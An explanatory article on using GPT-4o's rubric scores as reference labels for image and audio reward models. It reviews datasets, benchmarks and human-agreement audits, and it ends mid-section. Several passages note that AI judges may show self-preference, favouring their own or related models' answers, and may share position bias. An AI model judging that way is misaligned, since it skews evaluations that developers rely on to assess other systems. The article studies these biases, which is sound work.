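# GPT-4o rubric scores as reference labels for vision-language and audio reward models

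## What does it mean to use GPT-4o's rubric scores as ground truth?

A reward model scores or ranks an AI system's answers so that developers can train another model on the result or filter its output. Developers test a reward model on preference pairs, each with a prompt, a better answer (the chosen answer) and a worse one (the rejected answer). The reward model earns a point whenever it ranks the chosen answer first. For this test to work, the better answer in each pair must be labeled in advance. For answers about images and sound, these labels often come from GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in May 2024, instead of from people. GPT-4o scores each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and the answer with the higher total becomes the chosen one.

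Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. For models that read images as well as text, *BaseReward* (2025) describes replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Developers then train the model on the pairs. If it gives answer A the number a and answer B the number b, the standard formula puts the probability that A is better at 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)) (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Equal numbers give 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Training raises this probability for the answer marked "chosen", so a wrong mark pushes the model toward preferring the worse answer.

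Reward models are usually tested on accuracy. For one image benchmark, *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) defines accuracy as the share of the model's choices that agree with human preferences. If GPT-4o's scores replace those preferences, accuracy is calculated the same way but measures agreement with GPT-4o.

### Why a model does the judging

In this role GPT-4o is a judge, meaning a general model prompted to score or compare answers. The main attraction is price. Lambert puts one piece of human preference data at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and one piece of feedback from GPT-4o at less than a cent. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-4o*, lists prices consistent with that estimate. At $2.50 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $10 per million output tokens, a judgment with 2,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens costs 0.6 of a cent. A rubric can reduce the saving. Scoring two answers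 on four criteria, with a separate request for each combination, takes eight requests and costs about five cents a pair, which is still far less than a human label.

Speed matters as much when there are many answers to score. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which presents an open family of models, used Alibaba's Qwen3 rather than GPT-4o to rate 6.2 million answers on four aspects, with one request per aspect. That comes to roughly 25 million judgments, far more than anyone would commission from people.

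A model's ratings are also more consistent than those of a group of annotators. Developers commonly reduce variation between runs by setting the model's sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while model data has little noise and a lot of bias. Collecting more labels from the same model does not remove that bias. For example, a judge that tends to miss small objects in the corner of a photograph will keep missing them however many pairs it rates. Lambert still recommends trying AI feedback first, and expects larger operations to bring people back in later.

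### From two answers to one label

Rubrics can be specific. Lambert reprints one with ten criteria for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Five criteria are "hard rules" (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period), and five are "principles" about qualities such as clarity and tone. Often a model writes the rubric too. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to compress existing rubrics into a fixed form with two hard criteria of weight 3 and four soft ones of weight 1. They checked 50 by hand and found that 47 kept the core intent. In one of the three failures, the new rubric for a browser game kept criteria for structure and usability but lost the one for the game's central mechanics, so an answer could get the mechanics wrong and still receive full marks.

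Their data is text, but the procedure carries over to images. Somebody takes a prompt, for instance a photograph with a question, and collects two answers to it. The judge looks at one answer and one criterion at a time and returns 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. With weights w and verdicts z, the score of an answer is

score = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

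and the answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one. Since both answers face the same rubric, the division changes nothing about the order, and plain totals will do.

Suppose a photograph shows a bicycle with a basket of bread, leaning against a brick wall, and the question is "What is in this picture?" Answer A mentions the bicycle and the wall but leaves out the basket. Answer B mentions everything but adds a nonexistent cat asleep on the saddle.

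| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer B if the judge overlooks the cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right object | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No invented detail | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Complete | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Clear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

A careful judge gives A 8 points and B 7, so A becomes the chosen answer. If the judge misses the invented cat, B gets 10 and the label flips. The judge makes four decisions per answer, so there are eight possible single errors. Three of them reverse the label, one produces a tie (marking A as unclear), and four leave the label unchanged. For example, if the judge missed A's omission, A would win by more.

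The score margin is the difference between the two totals, which in the example is only one point out of ten. Most pipelines discard the margin, so a pair scored 8 and 7 and a pair scored 10 and 0 both become "A chosen, B rejected". Lambert mentions that Meta used such margins to train its Llama 2 reward model but dropped them for Llama 3, after the benefit had shrunk with scale.

Ties need a rule, and papers use different ones. With yes-or-no criteria and small whole-number weights, equal totals are common. If A had also been unclear, it would have tied with B at 7, and an incomplete, unclear but truthful answer would have counted the same as a fluent one with a made-up cat. *Omni-Reward* (2025) has two benchmark settings, one that leaves ties out and one that allows "tie" as a third label. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) turns a reward model's separate scores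 into a choice with a rule that gives ties to the first answer. A finer scale makes exact ties rare. In *Apertus 1.5*, the judge outputs one digit from 1 to 5 per aspect, and the developers average the five possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, so a score can be 3.7. However, the scores for the four aspects correlated at 0.84 to 0.92, so their average behaves almost like a single rating of overall quality.

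All this is pointwise judging, where the judge scores one answer at a time. In pairwise judging, it sees two answers together and picks one. Xie and colleagues point out that pointwise scores can always be turned into a preference, but a preference alone doesn't show which criteria an answer failed. Pairwise judging also introduces position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To guard against this, researchers usually run the judge twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time. *Open Rubric System* (2026) accepts a preference only if both runs agree and otherwise labels the pair "Same".

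### What the label stands for

The finished label is a reference label, which a benchmark uses to mark a reward model's choice right or wrong. Calling it ground truth claims that the preferred answer really is better, or at least that competent people would find it so. Xie and colleagues make a weaker claim. They call GPT-4o's verdicts an "operational reference", meaning that the label records GPT-4o's verdict and is not human ground truth. That suits their purpose, because they want to know whether small, cheap models can stand in for an expensive judge. Their judge, built on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, reaches 87.5% weighted accuracy on held-out questions, which means it reproduces GPT-4o's verdicts about that often. They also trained it on GPT-4o's verdicts, so it could have learned GPT-4o's mistakes.

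Problems arise when a benchmark uses labels that were made as an operational reference, and people quote the resulting accuracy as if it measured quality.

The distinction matters more when developers use GPT-4o's labels to test a reward model than when they use them to train one. In training, scattered mistakes do limited damage because they partly cancel over many thousands of pairs, but the reward model learns consistent mistakes. A later test against human preferences can still expose what went wrong. Test labels need to be more trustworthy because they determine the reward model's score. A reward model that detects the missing cat and prefers answer A loses a point, and no later step corrects the error.

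*Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) uses GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, to rank whole systems by scoring the answers of models trained by competing methods, with the same prompts and settings for each method. Because such a ranking depends only on average scores, the judge can get many single answers wrong and still put the systems in the right order, as long as it does not favour one of them. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models, is one such bias. A good record at ranking systems is therefore weak evidence that a judge can label single pairs, especially pairs with thin margins.

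### Measuring agreement

The plainest way to check a judge against people is agreement, the share of items on which both give the same verdict. It flatters the judge when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, subtracts what chance would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. On balanced labels, where each rater chooses each of two verdicts half of the time, chance agreement is 50%, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. If two raters each mark a criterion as met for 90% of answers, chance agreement rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Rubric verdicts are prone to this because decent answers meet most criteria.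 Preference pairs are less prone to it if the better answer comes first about half of the time.

Judging whether agreement is high enough requires the human ceiling, which is how often competent people agree with one another on the same items, because kappa doesn't show how much agreement to expect. If two careful annotators pick the same answer in 82% of pairs, a judge that matches each of them 80% of the time does about as well as another annotator would, but that same 80% would be poor if the annotators agreed on 97%.

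A human audit, in which people relabel a sample of the judge's items without seeing its verdicts, supplies such figures. Xie and colleagues ran one on 100 text answers. The human annotator agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of the criterion decisions, weighted by importance, and on 96.0% of the 50 pairs. Disagreement clustered in soft criteria such as completeness and clarity. The higher figure for pairs makes sense, since many errors on single criteria don't change which answer ranks higher. The sampling also helped, because the researchers drew only pairs to which GPT-4o had given different scores, from a collection that by design contains one full-score answer and one very bad answer to every question. With only 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 87% to 99%, and the paper reports neither a kappa nor how often human annotators agree with each other. The audit is decent evidence for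 GPT-4o's reliability on text, though with wide margins of error, but judging whether an answer describes something that isn't in a photograph is harder.

### Which GPT-4o

The name GPT-4o covers several models, and a figure for one of them does not transfer to the others. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) describes a single network trained on text, images and sound together, but the model available to developers from the first day handled only text and images. OpenAI lists it with text and images as input, text as output and audio as "not supported". Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) introduced a smaller model that costs 15 cents per million input tokens, about a seventeenth of GPT-4o's listed price, which makes it tempting for large labelling jobs.

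The versions of GPT-4o that accept audio are separate models. Support for one of them, gpt-4o-audio-preview, was added to an OpenAI code library in October 2024, according to GitHub's *feat(api): add gpt-4o-audio-preview model for chat completions* (2024). OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini Audio* describes a smaller model that accepts text and audio but not images. A researcher can still give the ordinary GPT-4o a transcript of speech, but it then has to score the speech without paralinguistic information, meaning what the voice conveys beyond the words, such as emotion, emphasis, pace or accent. OpenAI described the same loss in ChatGPT's older voice mode, where GPT-4 worked from transcripts and could not observe tone, multiple speakers or background noise.

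The text-and-image GPT-4o has three dated snapshots, from May, August and November 2024, so if a paper names only "GPT-4o", readers can't tell from the name which one produced its labels. OpenAI scheduled the May snapshot to shut down on 23 October 2026, according to the forum copy of its *Deprecation notice*. The other two snapshots and GPT-4o mini are scheduled to shut down on 14 January 2027, and gpt-4o-audio on 20 January. After those dates, the models won't be available through the standard interface, so most researchers won't be able to rerun the original judge to check a label they doubt.

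## Which multimodal preference datasets rest on GPT-4o's judgment?

The datasets that rest on GPT-4o's judgment are mostly those developers use for training. GPT models determine a large share of the labels in the main multimodal training sets, but people set the final labels in two benchmarks built to test reward models. Several of these projects used both GPT-4o and human annotators, so it helps to sort the data by who made the final decision on each label.

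The use of GPT models to judge multimodal preference data predates GPT-4o. *Silkie* (2023) and its successor, *VLFeedback* (2024), relied on GPT-4V, the image-reading version of GPT-4. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang et al., 2024) then used GPT-4o to score answers about images, and *PaMi-VDPO* (Ding, Zhang et al., 2025) used it for answers about videos. *Omni-RRM* (Kong, Ma et al., 2026) paired the smaller GPT-4o-mini with a second judge. *Omni-Reward* combines a test set labelled by people with training data labelled partly by GPT-4o. Its test set is called Omni-RewardBench, but a separate benchmark that another group presented at ACL has the same name (Chan, Zhou et al., 2026).

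| Data | Source | Who had the last word | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | *VLFeedback* | GPT-4V | Training |
| LLaVA-Critic, 72,782 single scores | Xiong and colleagues | GPT-4o | Training |
| LLaVA-Critic, 40,100 pairs | Xiong and colleagues | GPT-4V for 25,000, people for 15,100 | Training |
| Video answers | Ding and colleagues | GPT-4o, given a known answer | Training |
| Omni-Preference, 41,000 pairs | Kong and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro, where they agree | Training |
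| 69,000 new pairs | *Omni-Reward* | GPT-4o, checked by three other models | Training |
| Omni-RewardBench, 3,725 pairs | *Omni-Reward* | Three PhD students | Testing |
| Omni-RewardBench, 1,375 pairs | Chan and colleagues | People, after eight open models had ranked the answers | Testing |

### Judges that nobody overrules

For VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated answers from 12 models on helpfulness, visual faithfulness (whether the answer matches the picture) and ethical considerations. The faithfulness scores correlated closely with the helpfulness scores, so the three ratings provide less information than three independent ratings would.

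Both checks against people tested GPT-4V, not GPT-4o. *Silkie* found 83.1% agreement on 100 random comparisons. *VLFeedback* later used 200 comparisons and found 76% agreement for general instructions and 71% for red-teaming prompts, which try to provoke harmful answers. With samples this small, chance could explain the drop. The later check is more useful because it also measured how often people agreed with one another, which was 76% of the time on general instructions. GPT-4V therefore did about as well on those instructions as another annotator would have.

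LLaVA-Critic is an open judge that Xiong and colleagues built as a free substitute for GPT-4V and GPT-4o. Most of its training data consists of GPT-4o's scores for individual answers, with reasons, covering 18,915 image-question pairs. The scoring instructions came from seven benchmarks that already used a GPT model as judge. Some of these instructions call for a reference answer, which GPT-4o also wrote. If GPT-4o missed a detail in an image when writing the reference, the reference couldn't help it notice that detail when scoring.

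GPT-4o did not choose the better answer in any of LLaVA-Critic's 40,100 pairs. Half come from VLFeedback, where Xiong and colleagues picked pairs whose average GPT-4V scores differed by more than 0.6, and another 5,000 are VLFeedback ties. People compared the answers in 9,400 pairs and, in the other 5,700, corrected a model's answer to produce the better one. GPT-4o only wrote justifications for these existing verdicts, including any that were wrong. Across all 113,000 items in the dataset, GPT-4o decided about 64% of the labels, GPT-4V 22% and people 13%.

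The paper also uses GPT-4o as a reference for evaluation. On 14,174 examples, the largest LLaVA-Critic's scores have an average correlation of 0.754 with GPT-4o's. On a different benchmark, their correlation with human scores is only 0.393. The two sets contain different items, so the correlations can't be compared exactly, but only the second measures agreement with people.

Xiong and colleagues then trained other models on LLaVA-Critic's preferences and compared them with models trained using a reward model built from human preferences. The models trained on LLaVA-Critic's preferences scored higher on all six benchmarks at 72 billion parameters and on five of six at 7 billion, where the exception was MMHal-Bench, which tests for invented content. This is weaker evidence for GPT-4o's labels than it looks, because at least four of the six benchmarks are among the seven that use a GPT model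 as judge. A model that had learned GPT's preferences would do well on them whether or not people shared those preferences.

Ding and colleagues used GPT-4o more narrowly, to label data for a comparison. Their own method needs no labelled answers, but they wanted to compare it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. To get pairs, they cropped, shuffled or otherwise altered video clips and had a model answer questions about them. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the known correct one and scored it from 1 to 5 for relevance, accuracy, clarity and completeness. They used answers scoring above 4.0 as the chosen ones and answers below 3.0 as the rejected ones, and discarded the rest.

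The prompt contains the question, the known answer and the model's answer, but no video. This makes the task much easier, because GPT-4o only has to compare two texts, but it also means GPT-4o cannot check details missing from the known answer. If the known answer is "a man is sleeping in a gym" and the model adds that he wears a red shirt, GPT-4o cannot tell whether the shirt is real or invented.

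DPO training on the labels still raised the overall score on VideoHallucer, a test for invented content in video answers, from 48.5% to 51.2%. Ordinary training on correct answers reached 50.1%, and the label-free method reached 53.8%.

### Benchmarks where people decide

The labels in the *Omni-Reward* benchmark record which of two answers better fits a stated preference, such as a wish for more detail. Three PhD students in computer science wrote the preferences and labelled every pair independently. The researchers discarded 23% of the items because the stated preference was invalid, and then 15% because the annotators' choices conflicted. The remaining labels are human, but they cover only pairs on which the annotators agreed.

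The training data relies on GPT-4o's judgment. Given an existing pair of answers, GPT-4o wrote a preference that would favour one of them, together with the matching label. For the two descriptions of the bicycle in the previous section, it might write "I want a short answer" and mark A. GPT-4o-mini and two open models then checked that the label fitted the preference. This is safer than asking GPT-4o which answer is better, since it can choose a preference that makes the label easy to defend. The training set covers text, images and video, so the audio part of the benchmark tests reward models on a modality absent from this data.

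Chan and colleagues used automatic scores first and brought in people at the end. Each question in their benchmark combines text, sound and an image or video. In one example, the photograph shows an open window, the recording is of a sliding rail, and the right answer is that somebody is pulling the window. A model that relied on sound alone answered "pulling the door".

Eight models answered each question and eight evaluators scored the answers. Few open models accept text, images and audio together, so image models received a caption of the sound and audio models received a caption of the picture. The researchers ranked the eight answers by each evaluator's scores, giving 7 points to the best and 0 to the worst. They dropped answers whose scores varied too much between evaluators, then took the answer with the most points as chosen and the one with the fewest as rejected. Two models, Qwen-Omni-7B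 and Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, both answered questions and scored answers, so they may have favored their own.

Graduate researchers then reviewed every pair and revised or discarded any ranking they disagreed with. They could see the automatic scores but were told not to assume that the highest-scoring answer was right. Such a review catches obvious mistakes, but a plausible score can still sway a reviewer, so it is weaker evidence than a human audit done without seeing the scores.

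GPT-4o was not one of the evaluators. The paper instead tests it as a judge, and when given captions instead of sound, it picked the preferred answer in 81.9% of pairs. Close calls are rare because each pair compares the top-ranked answer with the bottom-ranked one.

### Omni-Preference, where two judges must agree

Kong and colleagues built Omni-Preference without human labels to train Omni-RRM, a reward model for text, images, video and audio. First, two models of different strength, such as the 7-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, answer the same question. The researchers then have two "teacher" models, GPT-4o-mini and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, judge both answers, rather than assuming that the stronger model's answer is better.

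Each judge gives both answers a whole-number score from 0 to 10 and names a winner or a tie. The rubric has five criteria: fluency, relevance, accuracy and completeness, reasoning quality, and safety. The judges discuss each criterion in words but give each answer one overall score, rather than a sum of criterion scores as in the previous section. On the prompt's scale, 9 or 10 means the answer is excellent on all criteria, 6 to 8 means it has minor issues on one or two, 3 to 5 means it is deficient on two or three, and lower scores mean it is poor on four or five.

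These bands depend on how many criteria a response meets, and all criteria count equally. A description that is fluent, relevant and harmless but mentions a cat that isn't in the picture falls short mainly on accuracy, so the bands give little reason to score it below 6. Following the prompt, the judge also begins by imagining an ideal answer, which will be wrong if the judge misreads the picture.

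Suppose GPT-4o-mini gives answers A and B scores of 8 and 6, and Doubao gives them 7 and 6. Both judges pick A, so the researchers keep the pair, with average scores of 7.5 and 6. They would have dropped it if Doubao had picked B or called a tie. For each pair they keep, they use the better-formed explanation or merge the two. They also filter out near-identical answers, empty answers and refusals, malformed judge output, pairs in which both answers are poor, and cases where the explanation contradicts the declared winner.

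The table gives the paper's results for each pair of answering models, as percentages. "Weaker preferred" is the share of answer pairs in which the judge favoured the nominally weaker model.

| Input | Stronger / weaker model | GPT-4o-mini: weaker preferred | GPT-4o-mini: ties | Doubao: weaker preferred | Doubao: ties | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B / Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 14.0 | 11.5 | 16.9 | 2.4 | 16.6 |
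| Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B / LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| Video | Qwen2.5-VL-7B / Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11.3 | 10.9 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 19.4 |
| Audio | R1-AQA-7B / Qwen2-Audio-7B | 18.1 | 10.3 | 20.2 | 8.8 | 21.1 |
| Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B / Qwen2-Audio-7B | 28.8 | 11.7 | 25.1 | 8.3 | 26.6 |
| Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B / Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 31.9 | 11.7 | 28.4 | 4.2 | 28.7 |

GPT-4o-mini chose the weaker model's answer in 7% to 14% of image pairs and 18% to 32% of audio pairs. A weaker model sometimes gives the better answer, so these percentages are not error rates. The audio rates may be higher because the two models were closer in quality or because the judges chose at random more often. Purely random choices, with 12% ties, would favor the weaker model in about 44% of pairs, compared with the highest audio rate of 32%.

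Ties account for many of the discards. In the first row, 16.6% of pairs are discarded, and GPT-4o-mini's ties alone account for 11.5%. That leaves at most about 5% for outright disagreement between the judges and all the other filters. In the last row the remainder is 17%, so either the judges disagreed outright more often over audio or more pairs failed the other filters.

### What the human audit measured

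Kong and colleagues had four annotators with graduate-level experience review 300 finished pairs, 100 for each type of input. The majority human verdict matched the label for 83% of pairs (82% for images, 82% for video and 85% for audio). The 95% confidence interval for the overall figure is roughly 79% to 87%, and the differences between input types are too small to distinguish from chance.

The annotators agreed well with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.81. If they chose A and B about equally often and rarely called ties, any two of them gave the same verdict about 90% of the time. The labels therefore matched the annotators less often than the annotators matched each other. GPT-4V's agreement with humans on VLFeedback was lower, at 76%, but it was as high as the agreement between humans there. Some of the mismatches may be mild, since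 the labels could only be A or B and a human verdict of "equal" counted as a mismatch.

All 300 pairs had survived the filtering. The 83% therefore covers only cases where GPT-4o-mini and Doubao already agreed, and is weak evidence about the 10% to 29% of pairs that the pipeline discarded. The researchers had humans quickly check 5% of the discarded conflicts and report that hallucinated or malformed outputs dominated, but they give no agreement figure. The 83% also doesn't measure GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on its own. The same paper reports that GPT-4o-mini scored 59.8% on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of difficult image questions where guessing would give 50%.

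The audit used about equal numbers of easy and hard pairs, with hard pairs defined as those with a score margin below 2. Its overall figure would apply to the whole dataset only if the dataset had the same balance. A separate figure for hard pairs would have been more useful, because the margin tracks difficulty. When Kong and colleagues split benchmark pairs by the teacher's margin, Omni-RRM's base model, before any reward training, scored 69.6% on easy image pairs and 57.2% on hard ones. The annotators also rated the judges' explanations, and the paper doesn't specify whether they had to choose a preference before reading them. An explanation written to justify the label could have biased them toward it.

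### Why agreement between two weak judges helps

Suppose one judge is right with probability p and the other with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, either both are right or both are wrong, so the share of correct labels among the agreed pairs is

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Doubao's vision model scores 77.3% on VL-RewardBench, and GPT-4o-mini scores 59.8%. If their errors are independent, both judges are right on 46% of pairs and both are wrong on 9%. Keeping only the 55% of pairs on which they agree gives labels that are about 84% correct, which is better than either judge alone, but discards the other 45%.

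The agreement rates don't fit, although the result is close to the audit's 82% for images. The pipeline kept 83% of image pairs from one source and 90% from the other, far more than 55%. So either Omni-Preference is easier than VL-RewardBench, or the judges make many of the same mistakes. If the pairs were just easier and mistakes were still independent, judges who agreed this often would be right on about 99% of the agreed pairs, not the 82% found in the audit. The extra hard pairs in the audit and some human "equal" verdicts may account for part of the gap, but shared mistakes probably account for much of it. For example, if both judges miss the invented cat, they agree on the wrong answer and the pair passes every filter.

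Judges can also share a position bias. The procedure in the paper's appendix doesn't rerun the comparison with the answers in reverse order, so if both judges favor the answer shown first, their agreement won't show it.

Even so, the 7-billion-parameter version of Omni-RRM, trained on these labels, outperforms GPT-4o-mini, which helped produce them. It scores 67.1% on VL-RewardBench and 72.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, another test with human labels, compared with 59.8% and 61.9% for GPT-4o-mini. It scores lower than Doubao on the first benchmark and higher on the second. Part of Omni-RRM's performance comes from the written explanations in its training, since a version trained the same way without them averaged 64.4% across four benchmarks, compared with 71.8% for the full model.

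Kong and colleagues also compared their image data with an equally large part of LLaVA-Critic's. After supervised training, in which a model imitates the examples, the model trained on their data scored 60.5% on VL-RewardBench, and the one trained on LLaVA-Critic's scored 58.3%. After reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good verdicts, the scores were 68.0% and 58.8%. But only the model trained on their data was also rewarded for well-structured explanations, so the larger gap reflects the training recipe as well as the labels. The small gap of about two points after supervised training is the fairer comparison.

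### How did the judges receive the audio?

Kong and colleagues don't explain how the two judges handled audio, although half of the sources in their reliability table are audio. Ordinary GPT-4o-mini doesn't accept audio, and the printed prompt for the judges has a slot labelled "Image file" but none for audio. They mention raw audio waveforms only when describing how they tested models, and they report no audio score for Doubao.

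They may have used audio versions of both judges without naming them, or supplied transcripts or captions. The judges may also have received only the question and the two answers. They could then still often be right by choosing the more plausible answer, since a vague or self-contradictory answer looks bad even without the recording. The 85% agreement in the audit is compatible with all of these possibilities. Until the method is known, the audio labels are not evidence that GPT-4o-mini can judge sound.

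## How often does GPT-4o agree with people about answers to images?

Published figures for GPT-4o's agreement with people range from below 50% to 96%, and the highest is for text. For open-ended answers about images, the figures mostly fall between 65% and 75%. Most of the overall spread comes from which pairs the researchers chose and what they asked GPT-4o to do with them.

### Why agreement on text reached 96%

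The 96% comes from a blind human audit of 50 pairs from PointRubric, the text dataset that Xie and colleagues built from GPT-4o's rubric verdicts. Agreement on single criteria was also high, at 90.9%, but the way the team built the dataset made agreement easy.

For every question, GPT-4o wrote one answer meant to satisfy the whole rubric and another meant to fail it, then graded both. The researchers kept a question only if the good answer scored 10 out of 10, the bad one scored no more than 3, and at least one other answer scored in between. This left 1,042 of the original 2,902 questions. If GPT-4o gave its deliberately bad answer a high grade, the researchers dropped the question before anyone could audit it. GPT-4o wrote 68% of all the answers it graded, and a smaller OpenAI model wrote the rest.

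The deliberately bad answers average 0.9 points, while the three other kinds average 6.4, 8.5 and 10. If the researchers drew the audited pairs at random from those with unequal scores, more than half the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. That answer scored between 5.5 and 9 points lower than the other on average, so few people would need a rubric to pick the better one.

A second blind audit by the same team compared science answers from a model before and after training. The human and GPT-4o agreed on 69 of 72 pairs, or 95.8%. The researchers excluded another 28 pairs because the human saw a tie or was unsure, or because GPT-4o's scores were equal. GPT-4o did reasonably well on the 13 human ties, scoring the two answers within 0.2 of each other (on a scale from 0 to 1) in 11 of them. But a pipeline that turns every score difference into "chosen" and "rejected" would still have labelled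 most of those ties. Xie and colleagues write that measuring agreement across other tasks and domains would need broader human evaluation.

### VL-RewardBench: hard pairs by design

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, looked for pairs of answers about images that judges get wrong. They took existing preference data on general requests and on hallucination, where an answer describes something that isn't in the picture. Four small open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, judged every pair three times with the answers in random order. The researchers kept the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong by majority vote.

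Five of the authors then checked these pairs by hand and discarded three quarters of them. In some, the answer labeled better was actually worse, or both answers were wrong. In others, the answers differed only in style, or the image was too poor to settle the question. So when four weak models all disagreed with an existing label, the pair was usually defective. The remaining 932 pairs are hard but have a clear answer.

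The other 318 pairs test reasoning, using exam and mathematics questions with known answers. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the responses, and the researchers matched responses of nearly equal length to form 1,204 pairs. GPT-4o drafted a label and a rationale for each pair. The researchers then corrected the drafts against the known answers, always preferring a correct response to an incorrect one. If both were correct, they preferred the one with more complete and logical reasoning.

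On a sample of 100 pairs, the kappa between two annotators ranged from 0.56 to 0.90 and averaged 0.70. If each answer wins about half the time, a kappa of 0.70 means 85% agreement.

Li and colleagues then tested GPT-4o as one of 16 judges. Each judge compared the two answers five times, seeing them in random order, and the answer it picked most often counted as its verdict. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the final labels.

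| Category | Pairs | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 183 | 49.1 | 41.7 | 50.8 |
| Hallucination | 749 | 67.6 | 34.5 | 72.5 |
| Reasoning | 318 | 70.5 | 58.2 | 64.2 |
| All pairs | 1,250 | 65.8 | 41.5 | 67.2 |
| Average of the three categories | | 62.4 | 44.8 | 62.5 |

The figure for GPT-4o in the paper's abstract is 65.4% rather than 65.8%. These results are for the August 2024 snapshot. Repeated votes raised its category average slightly from 60.3%, the average with a single vote.

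GPT-4o-mini scored 41.5%, worse than a coin toss, which is possible because of how the researchers selected the pairs. If four small models all wrongly accept the same plausible detail, a fifth is likely to accept it too. Kong and colleagues reported 59.8% for GPT-4o-mini on the same benchmark. A different prompt or voting rule may explain the 18-point gap, but the gap is large. Using 41.5% instead would lower the previous section's estimate of how often labels are correct when GPT-4o-mini and Doubao agree, from 84% to 71%.

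### GPT-4o as author, labeller and contestant

GPT-4o beat Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro only on the reasoning pairs, for which GPT-4o had drafted the labels and written some of the answers. The draft labels could have swayed reviewers mainly when both responses were correct and they had to compare the reasoning. Otherwise, the problems had known answers, and reviewers had to prefer the correct response whatever the draft recommended. GPT-4o may also have favored its own answers, or it may just be better at mathematics.

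The 70.5% figure is more useful here because it means that GPT-4o, as a contestant, disagreed with the corrected labels on about three in ten reasoning pairs. Either the reviewers overturned many of its draft labels, or GPT-4o contradicted its own drafts when it judged the pairs again. Either would be a concern for someone who planned to use the drafts without correction.

Li and colleagues conclude that judges fail mainly at perception and do better at reasoning. For example, GPT-4o-mini misjudged 67.9% of the pairs that depended on whether an object was in the picture, but only 41.8% of the reasoning pairs. The comparison is uneven, though, because only the perception pairs were filtered to keep those that small models got wrong. Qwen2-VL-7B got 80.9% of recognition pairs wrong, but it was one of the four models used for the filtering, so its poor result is largely due to how the pairs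 were selected.

The difference is much smaller for GPT-4o, which misjudged 32.4% of hallucination pairs and 29.5% of reasoning pairs. Chance could explain this gap. The benchmark is good evidence that GPT-4o misses invented details in difficult pairs, but weaker evidence that it is worse at perceiving images than at reasoning.

### Multimodal RewardBench: mixed sources of labels

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) has 5,211 answer pairs and did not filter for ones that models had misjudged. GPT-4o, accessed in December 2024, preferred the answer labeled as better in 71.5% of the pairs. Experts alone determined the labels in only two of the eight parts, although the paper describes the benchmark as expert-annotated.

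| Part | Pairs | Source of the label | GPT-4o's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | Three human annotators | 62.6 |
| General preference | 654 | Three human annotators | 69.0 |
| Knowledge | 630 | Answer key, plus experts who checked the reasoning | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | 514 | Answer key, plus experts who checked the reasoning | 67.6 |
| Coding | 582 | Existing correct code | 62.1 |
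| Bias | 508 | Fixed rule that "unclear" is the right answer | 74.8 |
| Toxicity | 500 | Existing labels for hateful memes | 58.8 |
| Short visual questions | 1,200 | Answer key | 87.2 |

Without the short visual questions, GPT-4o's average accuracy would be considerably lower, at 66.8%. In the two general parts, which are closest to the bicycle example, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 65.9% of 1,277 pairs. The answers in those parts were long captions and responses to instructions, written by two models drawn at random from a set of six that included GPT-4o. The researchers dropped pairs on which the three annotators all gave different verdicts or the majority saw no difference, so the 65.9% excludes many close calls.

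### Choosing between answers and scoring them

In all these image tests, the judge saw two answers and picked one. GPT-4o's rubric labels come from scoring each answer separately, and two studies suggest that models are worse at this than at picking between two answers.

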